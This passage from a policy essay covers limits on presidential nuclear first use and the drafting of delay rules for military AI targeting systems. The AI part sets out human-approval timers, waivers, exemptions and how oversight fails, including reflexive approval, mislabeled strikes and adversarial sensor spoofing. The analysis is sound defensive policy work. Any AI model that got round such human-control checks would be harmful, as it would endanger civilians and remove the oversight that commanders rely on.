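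They have not worked well against slower wars either. The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026, and the White House reported it to Congress on 2 March, according to *An Open Letter to Congress on its War Powers Obligations Regarding Iran* (Concerned Veterans for America, 2026). The 60 days ran out on 1 May. In June the House voted 215–208 and the Senate 50–48 to pass *H. Con. Res. 86* (2026), which directed the president to withdraw. The war went on, and American troops were still dying months later, according to *Hold Fast* (The Steady State and Curlee, 2026).

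The White House had said beforehand that it did not consider the resolution binding. The Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026) relied on *INS v. Chadha*, a 1983 case in which the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot overrule the executive by a vote the president cannot veto. Demand Progress, an advocacy group, argues that war powers are different because the Constitution expressly gives them to Congress. The legal site Lawfare argues that such a vote is not law but may still weaken the president's claim to be acting lawfully. According to PolitiFact (2026), courts have repeatedly declined to decide whether the War Powers Resolution is constitutional.

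S. 192 would avoid the *Chadha* problem because it would be an ordinary law, but to be enacted it needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. A president who thought it unconstitutional might then ignore it. PolitiFact quotes an analyst who expected the Trump administration to find legal reasons for not complying with a law against the Iran war. The analyst expected the Supreme Court to settle the matter, but a ruling issued after a nuclear strike could not undo the damage.

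### How quickly Congress can act

Supporters say that requiring the president to consult Congress about first use would cause no delay that matters. The academic paper *Unchecked and Unbalanced?* summarizes their argument that the president would keep full power to respond to an attack on the United States and would lose only the power to start a nuclear war alone. The Congressional Research Service adds that even during the Cold War, a nuclear war might have begun in ways other than a massive surprise attack.

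The argument clearly holds for Iran, because Congress had ample time to vote on whether to allow a nuclear strike. The war was eight months old when Back from the Brink circulated its appeal, and the threats the appeal described concerned a date after the elections.

There may not always be time for Congress to approve first use. An enemy may be about to use a nuclear weapon, and other kinds of attack also leave limited time to respond.

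Congress takes about a day to authorize a war at its fastest. On 8 December 1941, President Roosevelt signed the declaration of war against Japan about 27 hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor began. In 2001 Congress took three days to authorize force against those responsible for the September 11 attacks. Both votes followed an attack on American soil and were nearly unanimous. When members disagree, they can take much longer. The Senate's vote on whether to stop the war with Iran came 115 days into the war, and it was the tenth time the Senate had considered such a measure, according to Cato Institute's *Cato Scholar Comment on War Powers Resolution Vote* (2026). The president opposed that measure, and a president's own request for permission would probably get a vote sooner.

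The bill sets no deadline for a vote and does nothing else to speed Congress up, so a few senators could hold up the declaration for days. Just Security's *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One* explains that the War Powers Resolution has a faster Senate procedure for resolutions to end a war. A guaranteed vote within 24 hours of a president's request would make the wait more predictable without weakening Congress's veto.

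### North Korea prepares to launch

Suppose US intelligence agencies report that North Korea will probably fire nuclear missiles within hours. Congress would almost certainly be too slow to approve a nuclear strike before then. Some of North Korea's missiles take time to fuel, and satellites might see crews doing it, but a solid-fuel missile can be ready soon after it leaves its shelter. Congress can debate in secret, but it can't hide the recall of 535 members to Washington, and North Korea might respond to the recall by firing at once. Unlike H. Con. Res. 86, S. 192 makes no exception for defense against imminent attack, so in practice it would rule out a preemptive nuclear strike.

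How much the country would lose by having to wait for Congress depends on what a nuclear weapon can do that a conventional one can't. The president could still order a conventional strike immediately, which may be enough if the military knows exactly where a launcher is. If the launcher is moving, even a nuclear weapon may not help much. A submarine's missile could plausibly take 15 minutes to arrive, and in that time a truck traveling at 40 kilometers an hour could go 10 kilometers in any direction. If each explosion destroyed every launcher within 3 kilometers, covering the area the truck could have reached would take at least 12 weapons. A nuclear weapon has the clearest advantage when the missile is in a deep tunnel, or when the military knows its position only to within a few kilometers.

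Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 30% chance that North Korea intends to launch, and that a conventional strike has a 70% chance of destroying the missiles while a nuclear strike has an 85% chance. Using nuclear weapons would then lower the chance that North Korea carries out its attack from 9% to 4.5%, but the president would have started a nuclear war with a 70% chance that North Korea had not intended to launch. If the conventional strike had only a 20% chance of success and the nuclear strike 90%, the chance of attack would fall from 24% to 3%, and the case for a nuclear strike would be much harder to dismiss. Either kind of strike might also provoke North Korea into firing any missiles that survived.

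A president could have very little time to decide whether to launch a preemptive nuclear strike, and the bill would settle that decision in advance by ruling out a strike without Congress's approval. Anyone who thinks such a strike could ever be right has a good reason to oppose the bill as written or to want an exception. But an exception for imminent attack would let the president act on the kind of intelligence that has been wrong before.

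### A biological attack

A biological attack leaves more time, because people fall ill over days and investigators may need months to find out who was responsible. In autumn 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to news organizations and two senators, killing five people. Some officials and commentators suspected Iraq. In 2008 the FBI concluded that the sender was an American scientist at an Army laboratory. Waiting a few days for Congress would have been a negligible delay compared with the investigation, and the debate might have exposed how weak the evidence against Iraq was.

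Secrecy matters less here too, since the whole country would know about the attack. A public debate could still prompt the attacker's leaders to hide and to move their remaining stocks. Conventional weapons could reach most of the likely targets, including laboratories and military bases. A nuclear explosion might burn up germs that an ordinary bomb would scatter, but that is a reason to use a nuclear weapon only if the military knows where the germs are and cannot seize them or seal them in.

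Deterrence is a more serious concern. A government considering a biological attack may fear a president who can order a nuclear response within the hour more than it fears a vote in Congress. But Congress declared war on Japan in 1941 with only one vote against, so an enemy that had killed thousands of Americans with a disease could not count on Congress to hesitate.

### An ally losing a conventional war

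Suppose Russia invades a NATO member and allied forces are losing. The war would last days or weeks, so Congress would have time to meet and vote on nuclear first use, but it might refuse to approve it.

A public refusal by Congress could weaken the nuclear threat more than never asking for approval. Until the vote, Russia would have to worry that the United States might use nuclear weapons, but after a defeat it would know that the president could not lawfully do so. A president who expected to lose would therefore avoid asking, and the threat would fade anyway. A debate would compromise operational secrecy less than in the North Korean case, because a threat meant to halt an advancing army has to be public. Russia could still use the time to spread its troops out.

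In this case, conventional force may also not be enough, since by assumption it is already failing. But nuclear weapons would not necessarily save the ally. Strikes on Russian troops inside the ally's borders would kill the people the United States was trying to protect, and strikes on Russia could bring a nuclear reply. Dumbacher notes that when President Putin threatened to use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine in 2022, the United States said it would respond with conventional forces.

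Some supporters accept that Congress might never approve first use and don't see this as a flaw. Ploughshares Fund's *Congress Takes on Trump's Sole Authority to Use Nuclear Weapons* quotes Joe Biden, then vice president, as saying in January 2017 that it was hard to imagine a plausible situation in which the United States would need to use nuclear weapons first. The veto does little harm if he was right, but an ally is the country most likely to suffer if he was wrong.

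### What allies might do

The United States has promised to defend its allies with nuclear weapons if necessary, which gives them less reason to build their own. A Senate bill from September 2026, the *Reaffirming Extended Nuclear Deterrence Act of 2026*, makes this argument and calls for the commitments to remain "ironclad". Dumbacher says allies also want the promise to cover extremely damaging non-nuclear attacks. If S. 192 made Japan or South Korea doubt the promise, either might build nuclear weapons, adding another government that could start a nuclear war.

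The bill keeps the most important part of the promise. If an enemy uses a nuclear weapon against a listed ally, the president can respond as soon as the two officials confirm it. A nuclear response to a conventional or biological attack becomes less certain.

That response was never certain. In 1943 Roosevelt agreed not to use atomic weapons against another country without Britain's consent, but the agreement ended with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. In 1950, after Truman said he was considering using atomic weapons in Korea, Prime Minister Attlee flew to Washington and asked for a written promise that the United States would consult Britain first. Truman refused. NATO's 1962 guidelines promised consultation "if time permits". Allies already depend on what one person decides at the time, and they may trust that person more or less than Congress, depending on who is president.

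One can only guess whether an ally would build its own nuclear weapons because of this bill. Congress could reduce the risk by telling allies publicly, before a crisis, which kinds of attack it would be ready to treat as grounds for war.

### Lesser checks on the president

Other proposals would slow the president down less. The waits in the table are rough estimates.

| Check | Who must agree | Likely wait | Main weakness |
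|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting First Use Act | Both houses of Congress | A day at best | Rules out preemption |
| Certification | Defense secretary and attorney general | Minutes to hours | The president appoints both and can dismiss them |
| Consent of congressional leaders | A small group, such as any five of eight | About an hour | Probably unconstitutional |
| No-first-use policy | Nobody, because first use is ruled out | None | The president can reverse it at any time |

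In 2017 Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, two national security scholars, proposed requiring two officials to certify any order for nuclear first use. The defense secretary would certify that the order came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. Either could delegate the task, and the rule would not apply while the country was under enemy attack. In May 2025 Representative Scott Peters introduced a similar bill, which would require the defense secretary to certify to Congress that a first-strike order was valid and lawful.

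Knight-Boyle objects that certification gives unelected officials something close to a veto, and that people could waste time arguing about whether the country is under attack. The first objection seems overstated, because an attorney general who finds an order illegal is applying the law. Officers already have to do this, with less expert help.

A greater weakness is that the president can replace officials who refuse. In October 1973 Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general resigned instead, his deputy also refused, and the next official in line carried out the order that evening. Still, replacing several officials to launch a nuclear strike would take a president hours and alert many people.

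Certification would work fairly well in the North Korean case. Two people can answer within minutes, they can keep a secret, and they might ask whether a conventional strike would be enough. Certification is much weaker in a long war, when a determined president has time to appoint officials who will agree.

Requiring consent from congressional leaders would involve people the president cannot dismiss. Presidents already brief a group of eight on the most sensitive covert operations: the leaders of both parties in each house and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee. If each has a 90% chance of being available within half an hour, the chance of reaching all eight is only 43%, but the chance of reaching at least five is over 99%. A rule should therefore require consent from a set number of them rather than all eight.

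Under *Chadha*, Congress as a whole cannot block the executive without passing a law, so eight of its members almost certainly can't. A duty to consult them would be legally safer. The president could reject their advice but would first have to explain the reasons for a strike to people who might disagree.

Other nuclear powers don't offer a clear model. In Russia the president, the defense minister and the chief of the general staff all have access to the nuclear codes, but outsiders don't know whether a launch requires all three, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?*. In France, as in the United States, the president decides alone.

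A declared no-first-use policy needs no vote and could take effect in a day. China officially has one. The policy would let the military stop planning for first strikes, which might slow down a president who suddenly wanted one. But it would be as hard to verify, and as easy to drop, as a policy of riding out an attack. In their 2024 letter, Markey and Lieu asked Biden to adopt an intermediate policy of not using nuclear weapons first without Congress's express authorization. That would have kept first use possible to defend allies who rely on it, but any president could have reversed the policy.

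## Writing a delay rule for a military AI system

Nobody will have time to interpret a delay rule during an attack if the weapon it governs reacts in seconds. The rule therefore has to settle more in advance than a law on nuclear first use, which can leave the hard decision to people who may have days to discuss it. The drafter has to decide which actions trigger the delay, how long it lasts, what must happen meanwhile, what the system does if nobody answers, what is exempt, who may waive the rule, and how to record the waivers.

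The main example here is a proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) that Congress require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. The rule would cover attacks on people or platforms, such as ships, vehicles and aircraft. It would exempt defenses against munitions already in flight, and commanders could waive it if they notified Congress.

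### Which actions to delay and for how long

ARI's trigger is easy for a crew to recognize, but it omits some actions that could widen a war without killing anyone, such as jamming a rival's missile-warning radar or disabling a satellite. A rule that delayed all "escalatory" actions would cover both, but a junior officer would have to guess what a foreign government considers escalatory. A more practical rule would use a written list, which could include attacks on people, on crewed platforms, on anything in the opponent's territory, and on warning sensors or command networks. The list will miss something, but crews can follow it and headquarters can add to it.

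The trigger should also cover any action based on the AI's recommendation, whichever system carries it out. Otherwise an officer could copy a target from the AI's screen into an older system and call the attack a human decision.

ARI bases the length partly on the driver studies described earlier, and chose the middle of the three-to-seven-second range. For an upper limit, it cites research on combat identification, in which ten-second delays in updating positions made people significantly worse at identifying units. That research is weak evidence against a ten-second review, because the problem was old data, and an officer reviewing a recommendation can watch live data throughout.

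The cost of a wait depends on how far the target travels in the meantime. The speeds below are round numbers.

| Approaching object | Speed, meters a second | Distance in 5 seconds | Distance in 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast boat | 20 | 100 m | 1.2 km |
| Propeller drone | 50 | 250 m | 3 km |
| Jet aircraft | 250 | 1.25 km | 15 km |
| Supersonic missile | 900 | 4.5 km | 54 km |

A crew that sees a fast boat several kilometers away can wait much longer than five seconds. ARI therefore calls its five-second figure a minimum, and would let the armed forces require longer waits where an action is hard to reverse, many civilians are nearby or the target is ambiguous. A single minimum is simple and easy to test, but crews under pressure may treat it as the normal wait, so the rule should set longer minimums for particular kinds of target.

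ARI concedes that the United States would be at a disadvantage if China or Russia used weapons with no delay, but replies that American systems already have lags, for example while data reaches the operator. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the five-second delay would add to those lags. The disadvantage is greatest in a duel between similar weapons, where the first shot often wins, and hardly matters when staff are planning an attack on a building.

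### What an officer can judge in five seconds

ARI imagines an intelligence officer on a destroyer whose AI system is 94% confident that an approaching boat is an attack craft. She has time to read the number and approve the attack, but not to ask what else the boat might be, whether the radio signal that the software linked to the boat came from it, or whether the training data included that kind of hull seen from that angle.

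In five seconds she could look at the boat's position and course, but answering those questions would probably take minutes and a call to someone else. Even if the 94% is accurate, six of every 100 boats with that score are not attack craft, and she can't use the score to find those six because it is the same for all 100.

ARI divides awareness into three stages: seeing what is there, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next. Prediction depends on judging speed, and viewers in the driver studies were still getting better at that after 20 seconds. Five seconds therefore gives an operator time to do little more than read the screen. The operator may catch an obvious error, such as a "missile" climbing away from a civilian airport, but has little time to weigh conflicting evidence. ARI says that a minimum delay doesn't guarantee meaningful oversight and that operators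 also need training and displays that show the basis for a recommendation.

The drafter also has to specify how the timer works when several targets appear together. If 20 recommendations arrive at once and their five-second timers run in parallel, one officer has a quarter of a second for each. Running the timers one after another would give the officer five seconds per target but take 100 seconds in total. The drafter can require more reviewers or limit how many targets the system may present to each reviewer.

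### Required checks and what happens if nobody answers

A delay rule could simply require the officer to wait. That is the easiest rule to follow, but the officer may not use the time to check anything. When there is time, it is better to require a specific check, such as looking at a second sensor's raw data, calling the target by radio, or consulting a list of civilian flights.

Software can do some of the checking. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a 2025 study of military AI, describes systems that look for civilians or for the symbols that mark humanitarian sites and can pause an attack when they detect a risk. With such a system, the delay lasts until a person has dealt with the warning, instead of ending after a set time.

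If nobody answers before the delay ends, the system can hold fire, attack, or refer the decision to another officer. ARI's proposal is ambiguous about which it should do. One passage requires only a five-second wait, which would let a weapon fire in the sixth second unless somebody objected. Elsewhere, ARI says that human approval should be the normal requirement. The statute should state that requirement explicitly, because an operator's silence may mean that the operator is overwhelmed or that the enemy has cut the connection.

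The disadvantages of holding fire are greatest when the enemy jams communications. ARI calls jamming the strongest case for autonomy, but also says that an unintended attack is most likely to escalate then, because nobody can call the weapon back. A compromise would let a drone that has lost contact defend itself against incoming missiles and fly home, but not begin a new attack.

An instruction to hold fire may not be enough. In January 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, an Iranian air defense operator mistook a Ukrainian airliner leaving Tehran for a threat. He tried to report it to his command center and got no reply. Iranian investigators said procedure required him to hold fire unless he received an order, but he launched a missile. All 176 people on the airliner died. A launcher that stayed locked until the command center approved would have enforced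 that procedure.

### Exemptions and aircraft with people aboard

ARI's clearest exemptions are for systems that protect vehicles from anti-tank rockets and systems that shoot down artillery shells and mortar rounds. In both cases the target is a projectile, and the defender has at most a few seconds to respond.

An incoming crewed aircraft is a harder case. ARI's article applies the five-second delay to attacks on platforms, which would include the aircraft. But its longer paper exempts "time-critical defensive systems", and a Patriot battery could qualify regardless of its target. The drafter should exempt a kind of target rather than a whole system, because exempting the system would also exempt its attacks on crewed aircraft.

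Even that would not have protected the British Tornado in 2003, because the Patriot computer had labeled it a missile. The exemption should therefore depend on evidence that rules out an aircraft, such as a speed or height at which no crewed aircraft flies. If the evidence is unclear, the delay should apply.

There is often time for the delay. A jet 50 kilometers away, flying at 250 meters a second, needs 200 seconds to arrive, though it may be able to fire sooner. If it fires, the crew can shoot at the missile immediately but still wait out the delay before shooting at the aircraft. The aircraft may fire again during that time, so a rule could shorten the wait to five seconds for an aircraft that has already attacked.

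### Waivers and their records

ARI would let operational commanders waive the delay when the mission requires it. These commanders know the local conditions, but they are also under the most pressure to act. A more senior commander would be somewhat removed from that pressure but would take longer to answer.

If the rule requires a five-second delay, a commander can't ask for a waiver after the threat appears, because asking would take longer than waiting. Waivers will therefore nearly always be granted in advance and cover a period of time. Each should name the area, the kinds of target and an end date, so that a waiver meant for one dangerous night doesn't last all year.

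ARI's outline sets no deadline for telling Congress. The 48-hour limit in US law for reporting sensitive cyber operations would be a reasonable model. The weapon should automatically record the recommendation, what was on the screen, who approved it, how long they took and whether a waiver was in force. Someone outside the commander's unit should read those records.

ARI also wants developers to document, before the Pentagon buys an AI system, the conditions in which it performs badly. The rule could forbid waivers in those conditions, since a crew most needs time to check the software when it can't trust it.

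### Deciding before the crisis

The main way around the dilemma is for people to set limits on area, target, duration and number of shots before an attack. The system then acts at once within those limits and waits for a person's decision on anything outside them.

For example, a captain might authorize a ship's system to fire at missiles within 30 kilometers for the next four hours, using no more than eight interceptors. The captain can spend an hour on that decision, taking advice and checking a map of civilian air routes. If a missile then appears, the system can fire within those limits without waiting, because a person has already approved the shot.

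An attack may exceed the system's limits. If the system may fire eight interceptors without permission and uses two on each missile, it can engage four missiles, and a fifth will arrive while it waits for permission to fire more. An enemy who learns the limit will send five missiles. Raising the limit to 16 would help, but a faulty radar could then cause the system to waste 16 interceptors on missiles that don't exist. The system can reduce the problem by requesting permission to fire more after its fourth interceptor, while it still has four left.

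The opposite problem arises when an event fits the limits but the captain would have treated it differently. For example, the two sides might agree to a truce in the second hour, or an ally might fly target drones that look like missiles. CNAS points out that people can follow an instruction, such as defending a territorial claim, without starting a war. Software, however, follows its program even when the rules no longer make sense. Leaders who use autonomous weapons in a crisis therefore commit themselves to actions chosen beforehand.

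Narrow limits reduce unwanted shots but make the system wait more often. Letting permission last only a few hours helps, because the captain has to keep reconsidering it. Being able to cancel permission at any moment also helps, provided the connection works. Limits suit interception better than strikes on territory, because a missile in flight looks much the same from one day to the next, while the political meaning of a strike can change in an hour.

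### How delay rules fail

Officers may learn that the machine is usually right and start approving by reflex as soon as the timer runs out. The records would then show approvals bunched just after the fifth second and almost no refusals. A low refusal rate could also mean that the recommendations are good. The exercises suggested earlier can distinguish the two, but only if they include many false alarms. A crew that misses one false recommendation in ten would still have about a 4% chance of catching 30 in a row.

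An enemy may time an attack to fall within the delay. It might first send boats or aircraft close to the ship and turn them away just after the ship's defenses react, so repeated approaches of this kind are a warning sign. Starting the delay when an object first looks suspicious, before the system recommends an attack, leaves the enemy less time to exploit. Varying the delay above the minimum makes it harder to predict. But no timer helps if nobody is suspicious, as in October 2000, when two men brought a small boat alongside the US destroyer Cole in Aden harbor and set off explosives, killing 17 sailors.

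Commanders may label offensive acts as defensive to avoid the wait. Bombing a launcher that might fire soon could pass as "time-critical defense", although it is a strike on the opponent's territory. An exempt shot that landed ashore or hit something that had not attacked is a sign of this mislabeling. The rule can prevent it by exempting only shots at weapons already in flight.

Waivers can become routine because a commander who refuses one and loses a ship will face an inquiry, while one who grants an unnecessary waiver will usually face no consequences. Auditors should watch for waivers renewed without new reasons and for a rising share of attacks carried out under waivers. Requiring a more senior officer to approve each renewal would help. But if most waivers concern the same situation, the delay rule may be wrong for that situation.

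A fooled sensor can trigger an exemption. Researchers have put tape on a stop sign and made image-recognition software mistake it for a speed limit sign, an attack that ARI cites. ARI also warns that an enemy who can predict how an autonomous system behaves can manipulate it. An enemy who can make an airliner look like a missile could use the exemption to make the defender shoot down the airliner. Using two sensors that work on different principles makes this harder. If the sensors disagreed about an exempt shot, or the wreckage doesn't match the recorded target, the commander should suspend the exemption until engineers find out why.

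### Getting a rival to wait too

A country will accept a longer delay more readily if its rival also waits, but it is hard to prove that the rival is waiting. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast software with nuclear weapons, which inspectors can measure. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable test shows what an AI system will do. Even if inspectors could read the code and find a one-minute timer, the owner could remove it with an update after they left.

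Outsiders can still observe how a system behaves without seeing its code. CNAS proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modeled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which aimed to prevent dangerous encounters between the two navies. Countries would agree on how their autonomous ships and aircraft should behave near each other. They could also mark these vehicles, keep them out of certain areas, share information about deployments and set up a hotline for incidents. Each side could watch whether the other's vehicles followed the rules.

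One of these rules might be a "shoot-second" posture, in which autonomous systems fire only after someone has fired at them. If everyone followed it, no machine would start a fight. But a drone might mistake a flare for gunfire and shoot, and the other side's drone would then be under real attack and could fire back. A delay during which both drones move apart would give people a chance to stop the exchange. CNAS prefers rules that are in a country's own interest to follow, and warns that agreements fail when countries can gain too much by cheating. Submarine crews in the First World War abandoned the older rules on stopping merchant ships because surfacing exposed them to attack.

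Horowitz renewed the proposal in 2026. He expects such an agreement to work best in peacetime, and thinks the 1972 agreement only mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict. Notifying a rival may also reveal what a weapon can do. The United States and China already have agreements from 1998 and 2014 on encounters at sea and in the air, but CNAS notes that incidents continued.

The autonomous incidents agreement was still only a proposal in late 2026, but the US and China had taken smaller steps. In September they agreed to create a channel for AI incidents and to sign a memorandum on military crisis communication, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Officers from both sides met on 2 and 3 November (Global Times, *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels*, 2026). Церковный's *США и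 Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (2026), a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post report, says the two sides were still negotiating the memorandum in mid-November and that disagreements inside the US administration were slowing it down.

On 20 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement he described is broader than the 2024 statements on nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) describes it as covering "major" strikes and notes that neither government has explained how it will work. Like the earlier promises, the agreement sets no minimum time for the human decision.

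In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classes the AI dialogue and incident channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals' behavior more transparent. They have no enforcement or verification, but they could make a delay more useful because a government could use the time to ask whether an attack was an accident.

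That works only if the delay is long enough for a call and somebody answers. In February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. American and Chinese experts warned in September 2026 that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave one government with minutes to judge whether the other had attacked (AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026)). Regular test calls would show how many of those minutes it takes to get through.

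A wider treaty looks distant. The Belfer Center counted 129 countries in favor of a binding agreement on autonomous weapons and 12 against, with China in favor and the United States and Russia opposed.

### A worked rule for a ship

In this example, a frigate is patrolling a disputed strait during a crisis, before war has begun. Its AI system tracks objects, recommends targets and can fire interceptors. The numbers below are illustrative.

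| | Incoming missile | Unidentified boat | Strike on a launch site ashore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum wait | None, if radar and an infrared camera both show an object below 15 meters, faster than 200 meters a second and heading for the ship | 60 seconds | 30 minutes |
| Required check | Captain sets the limits beforehand: 30 kilometers, four hours, eight interceptors | Crew calls the boat, looks at it by camera and warns it off | Staff confirm who fired, using a source outside the ship, and try the crisis line |
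| Who approves | Nobody at the time, inside the limits | Captain | Fleet commander, with the government's consent |
| If nobody answers | System fires inside the limits and holds fire outside them | System holds fire and the ship turns away | The recommendation lapses |
| Who may shorten the wait | Not applicable | Captain, to five seconds | Fleet commander, to five minutes, if the site fires again |

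The missile test is strict because a crewed jet can also fly fast and low, though rarely below 15 meters. If only the radar detects the object, an officer must approve the shot. A missile detected 20 kilometers away and flying at 300 meters a second arrives in about 67 seconds. If detection takes 5 seconds and the interceptor must launch 25 seconds before impact, the officer has about 37 seconds to decide. The ship can release decoys immediately because they harm nobody. If the officer doesn't answer, the ship may be hit by a missile that an interceptor would have stopped.

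A boat 6 kilometers away, traveling at 20 meters a second, takes 250 seconds to come within 1 kilometer, where it could do serious damage. If the ship's gun needs 20 seconds to stop it, the crew has 230 seconds before it must fire, which leaves time for a one-minute wait. If the boat doesn't turn towards the ship until it is 1.5 kilometers away, the crew has 5 seconds. The captain can then shorten the wait to ARI's minimum, but will have to decide mostly on what the crew already knows.

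For the launch site, let H, the harm from a mistaken strike, be 500, because such a strike could start a war, and let L, the loss from waiting, be 20. With q at 0.5, the waiting rule gives a threshold of 250 / 270, or about 0.93. The commander should wait unless it is more than about 93% certain that this site fired the missile on the opposing government's orders. A radar track alone can't establish who gave the order.

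Suppose all three problems arrive together. At 02:00 the system detects a missile, confirms it with both sensors and destroys it with two interceptors. At 02:01 it recommends striking a truck-mounted launcher on the coast. The fleet commander's staff handle that recommendation, so the captain can deal with a boat that appears at 02:02. At 02:04 the boat answers the radio and turns away. The launcher drives off at 02:05, and by the time the 30-minute delay ends at 02:31, it could be 17 kilometers away. The commander may have lost the target, but the frigate still has six interceptors, and the staff have had half an hour to find out who fired.
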